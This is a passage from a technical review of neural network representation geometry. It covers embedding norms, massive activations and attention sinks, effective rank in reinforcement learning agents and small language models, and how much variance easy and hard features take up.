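The fit was still good on a text of 17 million words. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, even the raw squared length accounted for 83 percent of the variation in information gain. With centring and stretching, the theory predicts a slope of 1 between squared length and 2·KL. The measured slope was 1.38 when u₀ was the mean vector and 0.91 when it was an average of the vectors for "the", "of" and "and".

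Rare words need a further correction. A word that occurs once has only a handful of neighbours, which can't resemble the overall distribution, so its measured information gain is high whatever it means. Oyama and colleagues estimated this bias by shuffling the text ten times. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so they treated the remaining information gain as sampling error and subtracted it. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled text would have taken too long, so for squared length they grouped words into narrow frequency bands and subtracted each band's 3rd percentile, roughly the value for its least informative words.

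The correction made a large difference when they used vector length to decide which of two words is more general, as "cat" is more general than "munchkin", a breed of cat. The more general word should have the shorter vector. Raw squared length gave the right answer for 94 percent of pairs in which the general word was more frequent, but only 25 percent of pairs in which it was rarer, so it mostly reflected word frequency. After the correction, these figures were 76 and 62 percent.

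The final layer of a language model also turns inner products into probabilities through an exponential, so the derivation applies there too. Oyama and colleagues found the predicted relationship in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was looser than for word2vec.

### Weighting attention by length

Inside a transformer, vector length matters for how much one token contributes to another. An attention head computes its output for token i as a weighted sum over the tokens j:

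yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Many studies had used only the attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1, to judge which tokens a head draws on. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) is the vector for token j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a token whose transformed vector has length 1, and 0.2 to a token whose vector has length 8. The contributions have lengths 0.8 and 1.6, so the second token contributes twice as much despite having a quarter of the weight. Differences this large are realistic, since the lengths in one BERT head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

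Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, even though changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator's contributions were small despite its large weights. Its weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they tended to cancel out. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has no useful information to add. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't reduce all of them at once.

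Rarer words also tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

This measure avoids a problem with raw lengths, which is that doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix would double the value vectors without changing f(x). But it measures only the size of a contribution. Two long contributions can cancel each other, and later layers may not use a contribution's direction.

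### Massive activations

Some of the longest vectors in language models belong to tokens with almost no meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined were this extreme. These extreme values were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

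A single very large value determines almost the entire length of its vector, because about 4,000 coordinates of size 0.2 give a length of only 13. Length alone doesn't show what that value does. It could have little effect on the output, like rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2, or it could carry information about the text or be a constant that later layers need.

Sun and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests:

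| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the models' performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 texts also did no harm, so their variation from text to text isn't needed. They act as constants, much like the bias term that many layers add to their output.

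The second result also shows that variance can add a lot to the covariance trace without measurably affecting the model's performance. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, compared with 0.3 for an activation of median size. Its variance was therefore about 220,000 times as large, yet removing all of that variance left the perplexity unchanged to two decimal places.

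Sun and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which can supply a constant directly. These models performed as well as ordinary ones and had no massive activations. The network seems to need the constant, and an extremely long vector is one way to provide it.

### The link to attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether one causes the other. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, which prevented its massive activation. The share of attention heads with a sink at that token, normally 85 to 100 percent through much of the network, fell to zero.

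*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the 2024 study, traces the steps in more detail. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows, which turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early feed-forward block then squares the component in that direction and multiplies it by a large number, producing the massive activation. More than 98 percent of tokens in the vocabulary trigger this activation when placed first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler trigger, a single input coordinate of that block.

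Normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one of size 2,600 and the rest of size 0.2, RMSNorm rescales the large one to about 64 and the others to about 0.005. Almost nothing specific to the token is left, so its key is nearly constant and many heads can learn queries that match it. Further growth has little effect because a coordinate of 12,000 would also become about 64.

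The same paper then trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Separate tanh-like function for each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

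Sinks survived in all of them, although the massive activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 40. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed something that the later layers of a finished network had come to depend on, whereas these networks developed without it and formed sinks by other means. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports the same outcome with another method, weakening the gradients that reach the value vectors during training. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama, and concludes that the direction of causation depends on the architecture.

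### Length in text retrieval

A search system can embed a query q and each document d, then rank the documents by the dot product ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ or by the cosine alone. For a given query, ‖q‖ multiplies every score equally, so only the length of the document vectors can change the ranking. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained retrieval models with both vector lengths, only one, or neither. The scores below, out of 100, measure the quality of the top ten results. BEIR is a broad collection of search tasks, and BRIGHT contains questions that require reasoning.

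| Model and test | Neither (cosine) | Both (dot product) | Document length only | Query length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BEIR | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |

Using vector length improved results for Contriever and RetroMAE, which had already been trained for retrieval. Qwen3, a general language model, did very badly when document vector length affected the score, even with 503,000 training examples. The paper's headline gain of 72 percent is Contriever's rise on BRIGHT from a very low score of 7.4 to 12.7.

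The clearest evidence that length carries information is that a Contriever model trained with document length scored 33.4 when the ranking used that length, while the same model scored 27.3 when it didn't. This model relies on length, although one trained on cosine from the start could put some of that information into directions instead. Query length is useful during training, where it affects how strongly each query influences the model. Models trained with query length scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher than cosine-trained models, even when the final ranking used only cosine.

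Vector length didn't help when the two inputs had interchangeable roles, as in rating how similar two sentences are. On that task, Contriever's scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.788 with cosine similarity and 0.784 with the dot product. Keeping the vector length for only one of the two sentences reduced the correlation to about 0.4.

*PACE* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared cosine and dot-product training in models that embed both text and images. Training with the dot product from the start was less stable and gave worse results. Among matching pairs, the cosine and the logarithm of the product of the two lengths had a correlation of −0.78, so pairs with longer vectors tended to be less well aligned. Their method trains on cosine first and then switches to the dot product, which weakened the correlation to −0.11. The smaller model scored 59.0 on a set of 36 tasks, compared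 with 57.2 when the second stage also used cosine.

Li and colleagues interpret the weak correlation as a sign that length and direction carry complementary information, but a length that was pure noise would also be uncorrelated with the cosine. The gain of 1.8 points is better evidence, though it could come partly from improved directions. Ranking by cosine alone with the finished model, as Feng and Watanabe did, would show how much of the gain comes from the directions.

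### When length can't affect the output

If a model is trained with a cosine loss and its users compare embeddings by cosine, length doesn't affect any score. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of such a loss is always perpendicular to the embedding, so the loss never directly rewards a longer or shorter one. According to You, OpenAI's embedding models and two of Google's returned only vectors of length 1 as of April 2025, so the mean norm of their embeddings was 1 regardless of what the models had learned.

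Vector lengths can follow a pattern even when the loss doesn't depend on them. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step perpendicular to a vector makes it slightly longer. If the embeddings are trained parameters, as in a table of word vectors, those that receive more or larger updates would tend to end up longer unless weight decay counteracts this. Their lengths could then correlate with word frequency without affecting any comparison the model makes.

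In a transformer, the normalisation just before the unembedding matrix discards the length of the final vector. Earlier in the network, length matters even though each block normalises its input, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised vector. Adding (0,1) turns the vector (1,0) by 45 degrees but turns (10,0) by less than 6 degrees. A long vector is therefore harder for later blocks to turn. Rescaling the vector leaves the result unchanged only if all later additions are rescaled by the same factor.

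Even that equivalence holds only if arithmetic is exact. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store, about 65,500. They became infinite, and training failed.

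## Effective rank and performance in reinforcement learning agents and small language models

The covariance trace can be the same whether embeddings vary a lot in one direction or a little in many. The difference could matter, because embeddings that all lie along one line can't easily represent several facts about an input at once. Effective rank measures this difference. Many researchers have reported that networks with low effective rank perform badly, and some have concluded that low rank is the cause.

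### Two definitions of effective rank

Both common definitions of effective rank start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the matrix whose rows are the vectors. If the vectors are centred, σᵢ²/N is the variance along the i-th principal axis, and these variances add up to the covariance trace. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, but a little noise makes nearly all of them nonzero.

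Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a threshold. Their effective rank is the smallest number k of singular values that makes up at least 99 percent of the total:

(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

The other definition comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), divide each singular value by the total to get its share pᵢ, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

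effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here are both for three sets of singular values with the same sum of squares, and therefore the same trace:

| Singular values | Sum of squares | Threshold form | Entropy form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 100 | 4 | 3.08 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row the shares are 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625. The first three sum to only 94 percent, so the threshold form counts all four. The entropy is 1.125, and exp(1.125) is 3.08. Some researchers compute the shares from the squared singular values instead, which gives 1.92 for the same row, so effective ranks from different papers often aren't comparable.

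Roy and Vetterli prove that rescaling or rotating the vectors leaves the effective rank unchanged, which makes it more robust than the trace. But stretching one coordinate changes the effective rank, so two networks with identical outputs can have different effective ranks.

### Rank collapse in Q-learning

In Q-learning, a network estimates how much reward will follow each action an agent could take. The true totals are unknown during training, so the network learns from a target made of the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. This use of its own estimates is called bootstrapping. Each estimate is a linear readout of the last hidden layer's embedding.

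Kumar and colleagues measured the effective rank of these embeddings for agents that play Atari games, control simulated bodies or navigate small grids. After an initial period the rank fell, and the agents' scores usually fell with it. In Atari, the embeddings had 512 coordinates but ended with an effective rank of 20 to 100. Quadrupling the data didn't prevent the fall, and more training updates per step of play made it steeper.

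To find the cause, they varied the training. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from random weights in each round, and when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy. It did not fall when they trained the network on the total rewards that actually followed, without bootstrapping.

A simplified model of their analysis explains why the estimates concentrate on fewer directions. After k rounds of bootstrapping, the part of the estimate along a given direction has grown by a factor of 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1), where s depends on the direction. This sum approaches 10 when s = 0.9 and 2 when s = 0.5, so if the parts along two such directions start out equal, one eventually becomes about five times as large as the other.

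Some evidence also suggested that the collapse does harm. On the grid tasks, where the true values are known, even the best linear readout of the collapsed embeddings fitted those values worse and worse. On offline Atari data, a penalty on the singular values that controlled the collapse improved the agents' scores. This was an intervention, but the penalty also changes much else about the embeddings. Kumar and colleagues say only that rank collapse is strongly associated with poor performance, and don't claim that it is the only problem in Q-learning.

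### The correlation in narrow and broad sweeps

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the link held across a wider range of training settings in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022). They used recorded data from three sets of tasks: bsuite (small diagnostic problems), Atari, and DeepMind Lab (three-dimensional worlds that require memory). One Atari experiment covered 12 learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, with 20 million updates each. Another covered 128 combinations of other settings, such as activation function, amount of data and extra losses.

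In a narrow set of agents that shared one algorithm and a small batch size but differed in learning rate, agents with higher effective ranks scored higher. This correlation disappeared and almost reversed when the comparison included other models and settings. The broader set included agents with collapsed ranks that scored as well as the best in the narrow set, and high-rank agents that scored badly. The decision transformer study compared only three types of agent, so it could not have detected a reversal of this kind.

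In their causal diagram, choices made before training, such as the task, the architecture and the learning rate, affect both rank and performance. So do quantities that change during training, such as the size of the weights. These shared causes alone can produce a correlation between rank and performance.

Nobody can set the rank of a network directly, so Gulcehre and colleagues compared the scores of networks above and below various rank thresholds. They call the difference an "average treatment effect", but acknowledge that it needn't be causal. Among networks with ReLU activations, those above the median rank had normalised scores 1.15 higher on the game Gravitar and 0.09 higher on Asterix. With tanh activations, the difference was only 0.19 on Gravitar and close to zero on Asterix.

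The activation function also had the largest effect on rank. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by an average of 67, while cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered it by 54. Several changes raised the rank without improving performance. Adding a strong loss that pushed the embeddings of different screens apart prevented the collapse in rank but lowered the scores. Agents that imitated the recorded actions had much higher ranks than Q-learning agents but earned less reward.

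### Dead units and the three phases of training

The difference between ReLU and tanh networks suggests a more specific cause, which is dead units. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every input. If 480 of a layer's 512 units are dead, the layer has a rank of at most 32 and has lost most of its capacity to learn. Dead units can therefore lower both rank and performance. Tanh units don't die in this way, which fits the much weaker correlation in tanh networks.

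Dead units also help to separate two quite different situations in which the rank is low. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of ReLU agents:

| Phase | Effective rank | Dead units | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls within a few updates, sometimes below 10, then starts to recover | Few | Simple, with low scores |
| 2 | Rises, then levels off | | Complex, with high scores |
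| 3 | Collapses again, often to 1 | Many | Scores often collapse |

Not every agent goes through all three phases. At a very low learning rate an agent may never leave phase 1, and at a high learning rate it soon reaches phase 3. Both agents have low rank, but the first has hardly begun to learn, while the second has broken down. The fall in rank during phase 1 does not visibly hurt performance, and some agents improve as it happens.

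A practical use for rank would be to choose among agents without running them. Gulcehre and colleagues trained Atari agents with 12 learning rates and picked either the one with the highest rank or the one with the fewest dead units. They then measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent falls short of the best. After 2 million updates, the average regret was 0.24 for rank and 0.45 for dead units. After 20 million, it was 0.40 and 0.25, respectively. The standard errors are around 0.1, so neither gap is conclusive, but the reversal is plausible because most of the agents had low ranks by then. Choosing between the two measures would therefore require knowing which phase the agents were in.

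### Later tests in reinforcement learning

Researchers still use falling rank to diagnose failing agents. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), for example, cites it alongside falling scores as evidence that the representation of a multi-task Atari agent had collapsed. The most detailed recent test suggests that agents can recover from such a collapse. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies in 612 runs. Each agent has a "critic", a network that estimates future reward with bootstrapping. The team made the critics unusually wide and left out normalisation so that many would fail.

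On HalfCheetah, critics with low ranks and more than three quarters of their units inactive kept learning, and the agents' scores continued to rise. On Walker2d and Ant, some runs failed because the critic's loss exploded, while others with the same settings survived. The team tried to forecast which would fail from measurements taken at step 15,000 of 80,000. The scores below are the probability that a measurement ranks a failing run above a surviving one, so 0.5 is chance:

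| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

So the fall in rank was about as good a predictor as the growth of the estimates. But in 24 failing runs with more frequent measurements, the estimates began to grow first. The rank departed from its usual level in 14 of them, typically 500 steps later, so the falling rank probably did not trigger the growth. Rank collapse may still harm performance, because periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critics raised the final score in all six matched pairs of runs, though a reset changes far more than the rank.

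*Force without transmission* (2026) describes attempts to repair deep networks whose rank had collapsed. Adding two extra loss terms on the representation failed in all 10 cases. Their typical gradients were only 0.4 percent and 8 percent as large as the task's, so they had little effect on the weights. Reopening a blocked path through the network helped. Right after the change, none of 18 networks at the weaker setting and 4 at the stronger one had a rank above the recovery threshold, and the rest of the recovery came from further learning. The low rank in these networks was a symptom of the blocked path, which the extra loss terms didn't reopen.

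Averaging can hide differences in rank as well. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network to control Spot, a four-legged robot, and measured how many independent ways the network's actions respond to small changes in what it senses. On average, this effective rank was 9.85 for plain networks and 9.77 for networks with normalisation and skip connections. But in the second kind, the rank was 1.36 higher when most feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, compared with 0.11 higher in the plain networks.

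The second kind also moved more smoothly, and across ten controllers, the rank correlation between effective rank and jitter was −0.65. Because the two architectures differ in both effective rank and jitter, the architecture could produce that correlation without any direct link between them. Tommaselli and colleagues accordingly say they have only a persistent co-occurrence of rank and smoothness, not a direct link.

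### Loss of performance in small language models

Some small language models get worse late in training and then stop improving, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, trace it to the "softmax bottleneck". A model's scores form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. This table is the product of the final embeddings and the unembedding matrix, so its rank is at most d, the number of coordinates in each embedding. Representing real language may require a higher rank. Godey and colleagues found that models whose embeddings have fewer than 1,000 coordinates tend to develop degenerate representations late in training and then perform worse.

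Most of the evidence came from the Pythia family of models, in which saturation coincides with a low effective rank of the unembedding matrix. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model in the style of another family, OLMo, with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Its only architectural difference from the Pythia model was that it ran attention and the feed-forward layer in sequence instead of in parallel.

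Near the end of training, Pythia's loss rose and its effective rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo-style model. A second OLMo-style model, trained on fewer tokens in smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss didn't rise either.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. The second model supports the claim that low rank is not sufficient, though its shorter training gave saturation less chance to appear. Showing that low rank is not necessary would require a model that saturates while its rank stays high, and this comparison doesn't include one. The rank fell abruptly in Pythia and gradually in the second model, so a sudden fall might still be a useful warning sign. The team suspects that Pythia's side-by-side attention contributes to the problem, but hasn't tested this.

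### How training settings affect both rank and loss

The same study included 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), in six sizes with 18 training variants each. Across all of them, higher rank went with lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The team then changed one training setting at a time:

| Change | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, same number of tokens | Rises | Falls, then rises |
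| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0 or 1% | Rises | Rises |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot |
| More tokens | Rises | Falls |

Only the last row consistently gives the pattern that the overall correlation suggests. To keep the number of updates manageable, the team also increased the batch size in those runs, from 32 for 8 billion tokens to 512 for 128 billion. The rise in rank could therefore come from the batches and the fall in loss from the extra text:

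more tokens → lower loss

more tokens → larger batches → higher rank

No arrow in this diagram leads from rank to loss, but the two would still be correlated because the same setting, called a confounder, affects both.

The effect of batch size on rank has two plausible explanations. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, frequent words dominate the updates and push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. A simpler possibility is that larger batches mean fewer updates from the same text, which leaves the matrix closer to its random starting values. A matrix of this shape filled with independent random numbers has an effective rank above 99 percent of the maximum, so a high rank can be a sign of too little training.

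A partial correlation tests for confounding by removing the effects of the settings before comparing models. Suppose two models trained with small batches have ranks of 40 and 50 and both have a loss of 5.1, while two trained with large batches have ranks of 70 and 80 and both have a loss of 4.9. Across all four, the correlation between rank and loss is −0.95, but models with the same batch size have the same loss despite their different ranks.

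In the real data, controlling for all the settings reduced the correlation from −0.70 to −0.13 (another of the paper's tables gives −0.26). Adding rank to a prediction based on model size, computing budget and number of tokens didn't improve the prediction. The effective rank of the final embeddings had the opposite relationship with loss. Its raw correlation was +0.77, so higher rank went with worse performance, but this also fell to −0.01 after a simple adjustment for size and number of tokens.

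These results may not apply to larger models. The partial correlation was strongest in the largest models tested, at −0.48 for 75 million parameters compared with 0.02 for 4 million. The paper marks the −0.48 as statistically significant, but with 18 models and four or five control variables, the usual formula gives a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10. Current language models have thousands of times as many parameters, so the study can't rule out a stronger link at that scale. The study is also observational with respect to rank, because the team changed training settings but never rank alone.

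### What cosine similarity and isotropy added

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the mean cosine between rows of the unembedding matrix, and an isotropy score that compares the most and least favoured directions. The cosine mostly fell as effective rank rose, and it predicted loss no better than effective rank did. The isotropy score stayed near 0.5 in most models and dropped mainly when weight decay was weak. It slightly improved the prediction of loss, explaining about 3 percent more of the variance.

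A short calculation shows why cosine and rank overlap so much. Suppose all the rows have the same length and share a common component that is just large enough to produce the reported mean cosine, while the rest of their variation is spread evenly over the other directions. The effective rank then follows from the cosine and the number of coordinates:

| Model | Mean cosine | Rank implied by the cosine | Reported rank |
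|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.91 | 55% | 49% |
| 28 million | 0.79 | 79% | 74% |
| 75 million | 0.66 | 88% | 85% |

On these assumptions, the common component accounts for about 80 to 90 percent of the missing rank. But the softmax cancels any component that all the rows share. These models don't use weight tying, so the component has no other role. Most of the apparent collapse may therefore have no effect on the model's predictions, which would explain why rank is so weakly related to loss. Subtracting the average row before computing the rank would be an easy way to check.

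### Fine-tuning and quantisation

The team also tested whether low-rank models are harder to adapt by fine-tuning all the models on Python code and on mathematical web pages. Rank didn't reliably predict the loss on either. After fine-tuning, which usually makes a model worse at its original task, the models had similar losses on the original data whatever their rank had been. The models with the weakest weight decay, which had the most collapsed matrices, tended to do best.

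Rank can also fall during fine-tuning. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), as a language model learned to process time series, the effective rank of its text embeddings fell from about 165 to 25 and its perplexity on text rose. Training on a different kind of data could cause both changes, so this is good evidence that a fall in rank can indicate forgetting, but not that it causes forgetting.

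Effective rank was more informative about performance after quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Among the 4-million-parameter models, lower rank almost always came with higher loss after quantisation. The pattern held with a few exceptions at 28 million parameters and was inconsistent at 75 million. Some of the smallest models had extremely low ranks and predicted well until Kulkarni and colleagues quantised them, then predicted very badly. Across all sizes, the partial correlation between rank and loss was modest but statistically significant, at −0.21.

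Rounding could make the common component matter. If two tokens have the rows (100, 0.4) and (100, −0.4), the shared 100 cancels in the softmax, so only the second coordinate distinguishes the tokens. Rounding to whole numbers turns both rows into (100, 0), which removes that difference. Braun and colleagues found the same principle for noise in the weights. Another possible reason is that weak weight decay also lets weights grow elsewhere in the network, where large weights can make rounding more damaging too.

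### Where effective rank predicts performance well

The best case for effective rank comes from image networks trained without labels. Such a network typically learns to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photograph. It could do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same vector, so training methods include a way to prevent this collapse. Partial collapse is still common, and the training loss may not reveal it.

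Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, tested whether effective rank predicts how well a network classifies images. They trained 110 networks with five methods and evaluated them on 11 datasets, mostly by fitting a linear classifier to their representations. Among networks trained with the same method, those with higher effective rank were generally more accurate, even on datasets unlike the training data. Choosing training settings by rank alone gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them with labels.

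They also report that a high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it, and some networks with full rank did badly. They advise against comparing different training methods by rank, because other factors also affect performance. Many of the settings they varied influence rank directly, so confounding is likely here too. Confounding doesn't matter much for choosing a network, where a symptom is enough if it appears reliably under the conditions of use. It would matter to someone who tried to improve a network by raising its rank.

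In language models, the relationship can even run the other way. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the final embeddings of OLMo and Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, through training. The effective rank fell at the start, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. As the rank grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came later, while the rank was falling. (Kulkarni and colleagues cite this finding the wrong way round, with low rank linked to memorisation and high rank to generalisation.)

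In later stages of training, learning from example answers and human preferences raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and second fall in a small linear model. The second fall occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the embeddings had fewer coordinates than there were classes. This explains why the rank changes, at least in the small model. It doesn't show that the changes in rank improve performance, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

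The paper's most direct intervention was to remove directions from the embeddings and test the models on SciQ, a multiple-choice science quiz:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

The ten directions with the most variance were not enough on their own, and the models did not need them for this quiz. Li and colleagues take this as support for effective rank, because it uses all the directions. But the formula weights each direction by its share of the variance, and the ten that the models could do without have the largest shares. A large change in those shares could therefore change the effective rank a lot while barely changing the quiz answers.

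## Variance and importance in networks that compute an easy and a hard feature

Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from a language model and barely changed its quiz answers. Many methods nevertheless treat variance as a sign of importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding which concepts a network relies on, defines a concept's importance as the share of the embeddings' variance that it explains. This assumption is hard to check in an ordinary network because nobody knows in advance how much each concept matters. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks in which every feature matters equally.

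### The two features and their shares of the variance

The input is a list of random bits. The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Parity is hard because knowing any three of the four bits doesn't help predict it. The network has a separate output unit for each feature and has to ignore the remaining bits. It learned the easy feature almost at once and parity much later, but by the end of training it got both right on every test input.

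The team examined the last hidden layer, whose 64 numbers feed directly into the two output units. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the feature's value, then calculated the share of variance explained on fresh inputs:

R² = 1 − (mean of ‖e − ê‖²) / T

Here e is an embedding, ê is the regression's prediction and T is the covariance trace. For a yes-or-no feature, the best prediction is the average embedding of all inputs with the same value. If a fraction p of the inputs have the feature, and the averages with and without it are m₁ and m₀, the formula becomes

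R² = p(1 − p) ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / T

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, shows a network in which the easy feature explains over 50 percent of the variance and parity only around 5 percent. Each feature is present in half the inputs, so by this formula the two averages are at least about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for parity.

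Part of this advantage exists before training. A linear classifier can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. But training adds a lot more. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was getting better at parity.

### An example with amplitudes of 3 and 1

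Suppose two independent features, a and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network stores them as the embedding (3a, b). The variances are 9 and 1, so a has 90 percent of the covariance trace and b has 10 percent. A linear readout recovers both features exactly by dividing the first coordinate by 3 and leaving the second unchanged. With the embedding (a, b), each feature would have 50 percent of the trace, and the network could still produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues also found that these shares can vary in linear networks without changing the outputs.

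The difference in amplitude matters when there is enough noise. If each coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the readout uses only the sign, it misreads a 0.13 percent of the time and b 15.9 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would misread b less than once in a million inputs, so the difference in amplitude would hardly matter.

How accurately the readout recovers a feature therefore depends on the feature's amplitude compared with the noise in its own direction. If the noise had a standard deviation of 6 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second, the readout would get feature a wrong 31 percent of the time and feature b almost never, although the first axis would have 98 percent of the total variance.

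### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One possible cause of the gap in variance is that the network learns the easy feature first. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on parity alone until they had learned it, then added the easy feature. Parity explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than in networks trained on both features from the start, so learning order explains only part of it.

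The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, the parity of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The intermediate results differ, and no linear map turns one set into the other. A network may also keep intermediate results with variance that parity doesn't explain. If the feature is the parity of four bits, a unit might count how many of them are 1. The count determines the parity, but its average is 2 whether the parity is odd or even, so parity explains none of that unit's variance.

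To include every such encoding, the team repeated the regression with all 16 possible patterns of the four bits in place of parity. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together, but disappeared in those that had learned parity first, where in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher than the easy one.

The two causes together can therefore account for the gap, but the second measure tends to overstate parity's share of the variance, because it includes anything in the layer that depends on those four bits, whether or not the network uses it. Even in untrained networks, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did.

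### Prevalence, output position and other networks

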